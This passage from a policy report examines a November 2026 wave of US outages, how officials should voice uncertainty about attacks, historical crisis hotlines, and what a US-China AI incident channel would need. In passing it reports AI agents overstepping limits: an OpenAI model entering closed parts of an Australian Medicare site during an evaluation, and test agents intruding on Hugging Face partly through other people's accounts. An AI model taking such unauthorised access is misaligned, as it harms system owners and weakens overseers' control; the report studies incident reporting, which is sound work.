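On 18 November Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked President Trump and Clayton to form a red team, a group whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. He called the outages "too coincidental" to be business as usual and wanted a report to Congress by 1 December, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). He repeated the request after Trump dismissed the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who had said that the failures were not a coordinated attack. In the speech published in myMotherLode's *Schumer*, the senator presented the dismissal as a reason to doubt the official account.

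The administration does not appear to have formed the team. On the day of Schumer's deadline, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the contractor's technician had not known of a fault in the fibre-optic line when he forced the change through, as Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reported. A day earlier the contractor, L3Harris, had blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, but the FAA had not confirmed this, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. Eighteen days after the ground stop, the agency and its contractor still emphasised different causes, though both described a fault in an equipment upgrade.

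Schumer's proposal for a red team had some merit, even though the official view was probably right. Officials had mostly said there was "no evidence of an attack", and a red team could have checked how thoroughly they had searched. It would have needed to examine the companies' records as well as the government's, and two weeks was a short time for that.

### Many complaints, few outages

Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. Yet it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*).

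These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The number of reports depends on how many people use a failing service and how inclined they are to complain, and worried people probably check their accounts more often. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* (2026) found that Downdetector reports were the only evidence for four of the 13 services on a widely shared list of failures. Two of the four, Bank of America and U.S. Bank, said their systems were running normally.

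Several outages in one week are also less surprising than they feel. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Walker that people "generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies". If five major outages occur in a typical 30 days, independently and at random times, about one week in nine, or roughly six weeks a year, will contain three or more. But this calculation assumes the outages are independent, which the doubters dispute.

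The outages may have had a common cause that was not an attack. AI tools have been finding software weaknesses quickly, so companies and agencies are rushing to install patches, and each patch can break something. Clayton gave this explanation for some of the failures, and two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov that most of the wider outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching, according to The Vanguard USA. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, disagreed, telling Walker that the incidents had very little in common and were the kind of cascading failure that engineers have seen for decades. If Clayton was right, Rubio's "completely unrelated" was too strong.

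The phrase "AI caused it" can also describe outages in which AI was only indirectly involved. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) used it for outages that people caused while patching weaknesses that AI could exploit. A reader who saw only the headline might have imagined rogue agents.

Many people remained unconvinced. In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* survey of 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November, 46 per cent thought the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28 per cent a coincidence, and 26 per cent were unsure. The published results have no category for a shared cause other than an attack. They also cannot show whether official statements helped, because nobody had asked the same question before the officials spoke.

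### Three earlier outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC. It made the company's software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and Microsoft estimated that this crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. About four hours later its chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote that the outage was "not a security incident or cyberattack" and named the faulty update as the cause. He could be definite because his company had made the change and had already reversed it, but he could have made the statement sooner. Within hours, criminals were exploiting the confusion by posing as CrowdStrike's support staff, so there were also real attacks to warn people about.

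Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had trouble understanding its own failure on 18 November 2025. A change to a database's permissions had doubled the size of a file that the company sent to machines across its network. The file now exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed software on those machines. At first only part of the database had the change, so every five minutes the system produced either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected a huge flood of hostile traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate systems, then happened to fail too, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both.

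The company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that day that engineers were confident about the cause a little over two hours after the trouble began. While they were still looking for it, a spokesperson told reporters that there had been a "spike in unusual traffic" of unknown cause. The statement was honest, but many readers would have taken "unusual traffic" to mean an attack. It would have been safer to say only that services were failing and that engineers did not know why.

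Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The next day Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, said it could rule out a cybersecurity incident in its own facilities. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said the same day that the government was not ruling out any hypothesis, and a judge opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage. The company and the prime minister could both be right, because Red Eléctrica had evidence about its own control systems, but nobody had yet examined those of the hundreds of power plants that belonged to other companies. Seven weeks later the government reported that it had found no sign of a cyberattack and that a surge in voltage had caused the blackout.

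The drawback of waiting in Spain was that sabotage remained an official possibility for seven weeks. This can also suit a government, because nobody has to answer for how the grid was run while sabotage remains possible. But if Sánchez had restated the operator's finding as "no attack", he would have claimed more than anyone knew.

| Case | First official position | Time until a cause was known |
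|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update, no attack | Little more than an hour |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Unusual traffic, cause unknown | Just over two hours |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Operator: no intrusion in its systems; government: nothing ruled out | Seven weeks |
| US ground stop, 2026 | No indication of an attack, nothing ruled out | Eighteen days, with some dispute remaining |

The explanation came quickly when the fault was in one company's systems and that company also held the records. The invented outage would probably be more like the Iberian case, because several companies would hold the evidence.

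### Why a wrong first report is hard to correct

In a 1994 experiment, psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke and explosions. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Readers relied on the false report less when the correction also gave another cause for the fire.

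In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined the results of 32 studies on correcting false information. Corrections reduced its influence but did not remove it. They worked less well if the false claim had come from a credible source, if people had heard it repeatedly, or if time had passed before the correction. They worked better if the original source made them. Most participants in such studies read about invented events and had no stake in them, so the size of the effect may differ in a real crisis.

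This research suggests that saying "a new router in Arkansas flooded the network" will persuade more people than saying "it was not an attack". For the first day or two after the ground stop, officials could offer only a partial explanation, while more complete ones spread as rumours. Posts warned of a national blackout lasting up to 90 days, and one set of rumours centred on 3 December, which was only the reserve date for a test of the emergency alert system.

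An official's guess is also a first report. Mullin, a cabinet member, gave his theory about AI on national television, and some people will probably go on believing it. If the theory had been about Iran, that lasting belief would have worked against any later attempt to calm things down. A correction should also reach the people who received the false report. This is why Hawaii's 38-minute delay in sending a correction to the phones that had received its false alert did so much harm.

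### Reassure early or admit doubt?

Officials have good reason to reassure the public early. Rumours spread in the hours before engineers know what happened, and in a stand-off public anger makes leaders more willing to blame a rival. Reassurance will also usually be correct. If 1 large outage in 200 is hostile, an official who calls every outage an accident will be right 199 times out of 200.

But if a government would deny an attack whether or not one had occurred, its denial should not change anyone's estimate of how likely it is that one occurred. During a war, Americans could also reasonably suspect their government of hiding an attack to avoid having to respond.

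The best evidence suggests that officials lose little trust by admitting doubt, though they often worry that they will. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures such as unemployment statistics with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range barely reduced trust, while vague words such as "there is some uncertainty" reduced it somewhat more. These readers were calm, however, so the result may not hold for people who are stranded by an outage and afraid that it is an act of war.

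The crisis communication manual of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises officials to be first, right and credible. An official can do all three by speaking early about what is already certain: what has failed, what people should do, what investigators have checked so far and when the next statement will come. The official can then add that the cause is unknown. Unlike a bare "we are investigating", this gives people something to act on.

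Companies can also reduce surprise by telling customers before they install large updates, as Mullin suggested at the hearing. He said his department would hold a voluntary call with industry about it. A bank that had announced maintenance for Monday morning would have a ready explanation for trouble then, and an unannounced failure would deserve a closer look. Advance notice would not have helped with the ground stop, because nobody expected an upgrade at one remote site to affect the whole country.

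In the invented example, A's government could speak at 15:00 without knowing about the status feed. It could say that payments, cloud computing and freight are failing, that shops may need to take cash, and, if true, that hospitals and emergency lines are working. It could also say that the cloud provider has found no sign of a break-in but has been looking for only an hour, that nobody yet knows the cause, and that the next update will come at 17:00. It should leave out the traffic from B's territory until somebody can explain it, because reporters would turn it into an accusation. If they ask about B, the government can say it is accusing nobody.

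Such a statement would calm fewer people than "this is not a cyberattack". But A's government might have to repeat it for days while the engineers work, and it would still be true whether the engineers found a faulty status feed that night or an intruder the following week.

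## What can rival states already ask each other in a cyber crisis?

Besides speaking to its own public at 15:00, A's government can ask B a question. Rival states have been building channels for such questions since 1963, and several could be used to ask about an outage, though it is less certain that anyone would answer.

| Channel | What it may carry | Who answers | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
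| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | Any message between the leaders | Operators on duty, who pass it to the leaders | Several crises since 1967 |
| Link between the US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, open to cyber questions since 2013 | Formal inquiries about serious cyber incidents | Duty officers, day and night | Eight messages in 2016 |
| White House-Kremlin cyber line, 2013 | Voice calls in a crisis that began with a cyber incident | One senior official on each side | None made public |
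| OSCE contact points, 2013 | Questions about cyber incidents in Europe, North America and Central Asia | Officials whom each state nominates | Mostly tests and exercises |
| UN directory, 2024 | Questions about cyber incidents anywhere | Diplomatic and technical contacts | Mostly tests |
| US-China defence telephone link, 2008 | Calls between defence ministers and senior officers | The other side's defence ministry | Some calls taken, others refused |

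### Moscow and Washington

During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, a message between the two leaders could take half a day to arrive. That December the United States proposed direct links between capitals, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Soviet negotiators had also suggested better communication between heads of government, but only as part of a larger disarmament programme. The two countries agreed on the hotline separately in June 1963. It began as a teleprinter line, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to check their work.

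A second agreement, in 1971, created duties to use the hotline. Each country must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the hotline is for cases that need "prompt clarification". An AI outage that stopped card payments would not trigger the duty, but one that disturbed a warning radar's communications might. A government might still hesitate, because reporting interference would also reveal to its rival that its warning system may be impaired.

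The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three channels for cyber incidents that Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin added in June 2013. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had exchanged arms control notices since the late 1980s, would carry formal inquiries about incidents "of national concern". If a crisis followed, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak directly to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The stated aim was to keep a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis, which is the danger in the invented example.

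### The messages of 2016

The best-documented use of these channels came during Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, after American officials had tried several others. *Facing a Russian Cyber Attack, Obama Officials Struggled To Respond* (Miller, 2017) reports that in August John Brennan, the CIA director, confronted the head of Russia's Federal Security Service during a call they had planned about Syria. Obama raised the matter with Putin in person in September. On 7 October Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning of severe economic consequences, just before US agencies publicly blamed Russia. Rice told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Putin's reply, about a week later, was "denial and obfuscation". She found nothing notable in it except a reminder that Russia was a nuclear power.

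On 31 October the United States sent Russia a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. It stated that international law, "including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace", according to NBC Philadelphia. Press reports called the link the "Red Phone", but Electrospaces' *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) notes that the message seems to have gone by a separate email channel. Rice did not see the message as an escalation. Russian officials had often complained that Washington was not using official channels, and the message removed that excuse.

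The Senate Intelligence Committee counted eight messages, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. After their warning, the Americans sent technical details of the hacking. Moscow denied any connection and claimed that some of the same activity had hit Russia too.

The equipment worked and Russia answered, but the exchange settled nothing. Until the eve of the election, WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen. The episode is weak evidence about how the channel would work in an outage, because the Americans already believed they knew who was responsible and were delivering a warning, whereas A would need an answer.

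### What survived 2022

The voice line depended on particular jobs, and the White House abolished one of them, cybersecurity coordinator, in 2018. Joe Biden and Putin began new cyber talks in 2021. In April 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian official in charge of the talks said Washington had ended them and closed the channel.

The link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers lasted longer. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notifications required by New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Yet it still used the centres to warn the United States before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. The Kremlin's spokesman said the notice went out automatically 30 minutes before the launch. If the notice reached the American officers tracking the missile, they would have had some warning of what it was. In 1995,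 Norway's notice of a rocket launch did not reach Russian radar crews.

The centres probably lasted because their staff had routine work to do. Nobody needed to make a political decision each week to keep them open, whereas the cyber talks required senior officials to meet.

### Contact lists

The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and extended the list to 16 in 2016. Members are to nominate a contact point and to consult one another when an incident could cause misunderstanding or political or military tension. These measures already existed when Russia disabled Viasat's modems in 2022. A contact list cannot restrain a government that intends to attack, so its value lies in incidents that are not attacks.

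The United Nations opened a similar directory to all its members on 9 May 2024, when 92 states had named contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) reports that more than 120 states had joined by October 2025, which means over a third of UN members had not. Russia was an early supporter and paid for an event that month where diplomats discussed improving the directory.

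The directory's administrators send contacts "ping" tests, messages that check whether they reply, because contact details go out of date. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that only a few of the bodies running earlier directories did such tests. But a contact who replies to a test within the hour may still have no authority to say anything about a real incident.

The plans for the directory also raised the problem of who should talk. PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* (2023), from a Russian think tank, describes a Russian proposal under which a request would go to the other state's technical contact only if there were no tension between the two governments. Otherwise it would go to the diplomats. In a stand-off like the one between A and B, that would keep the engineers from talking directly when they had the most to tell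 each other. The article also raises the possibility that the receiving state might dismiss the request, dispute the facts, or ignore it because the arrangement was voluntary, none of which a voluntary directory prevents.

The working group that created the directory ended in 2025, and a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, took it over. At its first substantive session, in July 2026, several delegations wanted states to practise using the directory. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, records Argentina's view that ping tests would not be enough unless states trusted the directory in a real incident. Vanuatu's delegate said small administrations run several such channels through "the same handful of officials". In Vanuatu's view, confidence comes from knowing what will happen when somebody uses a channel, not from adding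 more channels.

Australia warned against overwhelming the directory's contacts or creating "unreasonable expectations of response". That is a fair concern for a small state, but a country in a crisis needs to expect some reply, even if it only says when a fuller one will come. The Netherlands saw most value in the directory where two states had no other line of communication. The European Union took the same position, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

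### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In 2015 they also agreed on another for disputes over cybercrime requests, but the regular talks around it faded after 2017.

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials for hours without reaching anyone senior, and the US ambassador got his first meeting about 12 hours after the collision. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after Washington sent a carefully worded letter of regret.

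By 2023 the US and Chinese defence ministries had their own line, but China still declined a call. On 4 February, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. China had already cancelled several military meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to resume military contacts in November 2023.

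In 2001 any answer needed approval from the top, so Chinese officials may not have known what they were allowed to say. The 2023 refusal was a protest. Better equipment would not have prevented either refusal. If B treats answering a call as a favour it can withhold, A may get no answer when it needs one and may take the silence as a sign of guilt. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. That habit matters equally for the AI incident channel that US officials announced that September.

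### What a denial is worth

A channel can carry a question, a denial or a warning within minutes, but it cannot make the denial credible. Suppose A puts the chance that B attacked at 36 per cent, as it did after one clue in the stand-off. If an innocent B would certainly deny it and a guilty B would deny it 19 times out of 20, the denial lowers A's estimate only to 35 per cent.

An attacker can also use the line to deceive. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed its leader. Carter said publicly that Brezhnev was not telling the truth.

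A false denial can also endanger the state that sends it. On 7 February 2018, as several hundred fighters advanced on an American position in eastern Syria, US officers used a line set up to keep US and Russian forces apart to ask whether the fighters were Russian. Russian commanders said they were not, according to Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of them, including Russian mercenaries. The question probably helped the two armed forces avoid a clash, but it did so because the Americans accepted an untrue or incomplete answer.

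A reply is more believable if a guilty state would find it hard to give. Three kinds of reply could help in the hypothetical outage, but each has a weakness.

A could ask B for records that A can check. B could let the company that owns the rented servers show A who was renting them and what those customers had told the machines to do. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an innocent B would do this within two hours, and a 10 per cent chance that a guilty B would. If the records came, the chance that B attacked would fall from 36 to about 9 per cent. If B refused, it would rise to 56 per cent, even though an innocent state may refuse in order to protect its secrets. A should therefore ask for something small that an innocent government could easily provide, such as the name of the company renting a few listed addresses. A could then call that company, which in the example is one of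 its own vendors.

If state A traces harmful traffic to servers in state B, B could offer to block it. A would know within minutes whether the traffic had stopped, and would benefit if it had, even if B were guilty. But if the traffic stopped at once, a suspicious official might conclude that B had controlled it all along, so B should explain beforehand how it will block the traffic.

B could show restraint by keeping its warships where they are or postponing an exercise, and A's own ships could confirm this. That would be evidence that B had not planned to exploit the outage, because a state with such a plan would lose its advantage by holding back. It would be much weaker evidence against an attack meant only to embarrass A.

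A also reveals information by asking. Asking about failed payments is harmless because the whole country can see them, but if A asks about the freight service, B could learn that the tankers refuelling A's fleet may not sail.

### Have hotlines changed outcomes?

The evidence on hotlines comes from individual crises, and nobody can know how those would have ended without a call. Governments also use hotlines mostly in dangerous moments, so simply comparing crises with and without them would be misleading.

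The best example of a hotline being used to explain a military move comes from the Six-Day War of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake, according to Israel. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship, which Soviet officers could have taken for an intervention on Israel's side. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, passed this on to Egypt, and no clash followed. The explanation was specific, and Soviet observers could check it by watching where the aircraft went. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the US Mediterranean fleet closer.

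In October 2020, US intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, much like the fear in the invented example. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, therefore telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. Milley later told senators he had been certain that Donald Trump did not intend to attack. China took no military action, though it might have taken none without the call. The call got through partly because the two officers already knew each other.

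Phone lines between armies can also help end fighting that both sides want to stop. On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes between India and Pakistan, Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart and they agreed on a time for a ceasefire. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop, so the call may have settled little more than the time.

Three years earlier, India had not used that line to report an accident that was simple to explain. On 9 March 2022 it mistakenly fired a cruise missile, which flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India acknowledged the accident two days later, after Pakistan's military had publicly described the intrusion. Pakistan did not retaliate, but its government asked why India had not told it immediately.

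## What would an AI incident hotline need in order to work?

India could have told Pakistan about the stray missile of 2022 almost at once, because its own forces had fired it. A government may take much longer to learn that a company's AI agents have caused trouble in another country, and it cannot report the incident until it does. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has publicly explained how it would work.

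### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first AI talks under the Trump administration that month, during trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

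| | United States, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two texts may mean the same thing. But if American officials took the term to cover only the most advanced systems, the channel might exclude an agent that books freight. Neither text defines an incident.

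On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what either side should report or what should happen after an alert.

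Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it would not cover commercial agents.

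It is unclear whether the promised November exchange on AI took place. As of late November, there was no public evidence that either government could send the other a notice.

### What should trigger a notice?

Experts in both countries see the danger similarly. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, warns that cyber incidents involving AI could easily look like intentional escalation. Experts have not agreed on which incidents governments should report, and three American experts gave VOA different answers. The table applies those answers to the Medicare case, in which an OpenAI agent entered closed parts of an Australian government website, and to the invented outage.

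| Proposed trigger | Medicare case | Invented outage |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo, a technology consultant: an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources | Yes | No, because no agent broke in |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution: serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts a hospital | No, as far as anyone knows | Yes |
| Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI | Yes | Neither, because the agents were doing ordinary commercial work |

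Triolo's trigger could produce many notices about small break-ins, but these would give the staff regular practice, and such practice probably helped keep the US-Russian nuclear risk centres open. Chan's trigger would produce fewer notices and would miss an intruder who had not yet done any damage. Sisson's categories depend on the cause, which officials don't know in the first hours.

Disease reporting offers a way around this. Under the International Health Regulations, a country decides whether to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak by asking whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A yes to any two is enough, and an official can often answer these questions before anyone has identified the disease.

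An AI version could use four criteria: the event has disrupted important services, it has reached systems in the other country, its cause is unknown, and the other side could mistake it for an attack. The invented outage would meet all four, and the Medicare case would meet at least the second. Whether the Medicare case also met the fourth would depend on relations between the two countries at the time, so the same break-in might need a notice during a stand-off but not in a quiet year.

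A government may also want to warn its rival about somebody else's system. A 2024 article in Lawfare described a hypothetical in which China learns that a third country's AI is behaving strangely and trying to reach critical infrastructure. The September texts do not mention this case.

### How a notice gets delayed

A hotline would need companies to detect and report incidents quickly, and both steps appear to have been slow in the Medicare case. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The access reportedly took place on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the event. If those dates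 are right, OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the access and at least ten more days to tell the government.

Australia is a US ally, and OpenAI could tell its government directly. Between rivals the news might have to pass through two governments. Suppose, changing one detail of the invented example, that the company whose agents route card payments is based in B. If everyone acts quickly after the shops in A lose card payments at 14:50, the notice might travel like this:

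| Step | Time needed | Finished at | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company realises its agents are involved | 40 minutes | 15:30 | To its staff, A's cloud region seems to be at fault |
| It tells B's government | 30 minutes | 16:00 | Lawyers object, or nobody knows whom to call |
| B's government checks the report and agrees to tell A | 90 minutes | 17:30 | The armed forces object, or ministries disagree |
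| A's duty officer informs A's leaders | 20 minutes | 17:50 | The officer does not understand the notice or lacks access to the leaders |

The channel between the governments covers only the last step in this chain, so a faster channel would save A only a few minutes out of three hours. If the company were as slow as OpenAI was to connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion, A would wait a week.

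A could shorten the first step by asking B about the failure. If A sent B the internet addresses behind the failing requests and the time they began, B's government could call the company and give its engineers a reason to check their logs. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as notices, and the states should agree how soon to answer them.

### What companies must report at home

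Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin make the same point their main objection to the present plan in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting them. A new federal task force is designing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot make reporting compulsory.

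The European Union and some US states have gone further.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for a first report | Would it cover the invented outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Developers of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Doubtful, because the vendors may use models that other companies developed |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Only if the law treats the agents as high-risk |
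| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful ones | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not, since nobody died |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason |

The European code also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the end of the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). These deadlines are too slow for a stand-off, though they suit the purpose that the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives for its own rule, which is to let regulators spot harmful patterns early. The periods also generally start when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI learned of the Medicare access.

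China's rules are faster. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four. Lee and Hedlin see China's weakness in how the government handles reports after receiving them. At least four agencies share the oversight of AI, and many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. The government might therefore receive a report within hours, but its response could be delayed while ministries worked out what the report meant.

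### Three systems that already send notices

In 1986 the Soviet Union took almost three days to acknowledge the Chernobyl accident, and did so only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Early missile launch notices were different, because the state sending one had planned the launch and knew the details.

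| System | What triggers a notice | How fast | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release of radioactive material that could matter for the safety of another state | "Forthwith" | In 2017 European monitors detected radioactive ruthenium, probably from Russia; Russia denied an accident and no state sent a notice |
| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | A planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | A notice may stop at the wrong desk, as Norway's did in 1995 |
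| International Health Regulations, 2005 | An outbreak that meets two of the four criteria | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | WHO first learned of the Wuhan pneumonia cases from a public statement by the city's health commission |

The nuclear convention works partly because radiation crosses borders, so a government that hides an accident risks being exposed by its neighbours' monitors. AI incidents leave traces abroad too, but these rarely point to a particular company, so a government that kept quiet about its own company's agents would run less risk of exposure.

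The health rules deal best with a government that stays silent. WHO may act on news reports and ask the government to confirm them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. WHO asked China about the cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020. Chinese officials did reply with information, but not until 3 January, later than the rules allow. A state may also consult WHO about an event it cannot yet classify, which is the position A would be in at 15:00.

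AI developers could adapt the practice of launch notices to their tests. The Hugging Face intrusion came out of a test of AI agents' hacking skills. If OpenAI had announced such tests a day ahead and listed the addresses it would use, a victim would have known whom to call about attacks from those addresses. The list would still have missed some of the activity, because the agents worked partly through other people's accounts. Developers also test constantly, so advance notice is more practical for a few large, risky tests than for all of them.

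### Who should answer, and what should they send?

American specialists disagree about how much the channel should attempt. Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) thought that too ambitious and wanted technical experts to meet regularly and compare ways of testing models. They allowed for a commitment to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. In September the two governments went somewhat further than this proposal, at least on paper.

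These proposals fit together if the experts who meet regularly also staff the channel. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which US and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because China cancelled those meetings in August 2022 and did not resume them until 2024. Both governments would need to promise explicitly to keep a channel for accidents open even when they cancel other talks.

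The present arrangement may be exposed to that risk. The first AI talks took place alongside trade talks, and Bessent, who has led for the United States on trade, was also expected to lead on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The current trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027. An earlier AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, produced little because the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats and political officials, MacCarthy and Schonander write. It ended when the US administration changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

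Triolo suggests that technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. The American institute is small, with an annual budget that Lee and Hedlin put at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Sisson proposes telling both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems. The staff would need written authority to pass a notice upwards at night without first proving it was important.

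The nuclear convention is a good guide to what a notice should contain. It calls for the time, place and nature of the accident, its "assumed or established" cause, how it may develop, and any protective measures, with updates as more becomes known. Allowing an "assumed" cause lets a government send a notice early without claiming certainty. For an AI incident, the sender could also explain how it is trying to stop its agents and list the addresses or account names they used, so that the recipient can look for them in its own records. The sender should also say when it will next report.

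Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and Chan expects cooperation to start with technical exchanges that reveal little. A notice could leave out the model's name, the customers involved and the weakness the agents exploited. The company could also preserve its logs and send a hash of them, a short string computed from the logs that would change if even one character were edited. If A later saw the logs, it could use the hash to check that nobody had edited them since the notice, but not that they were accurate or complete in the first place.

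### Three objections

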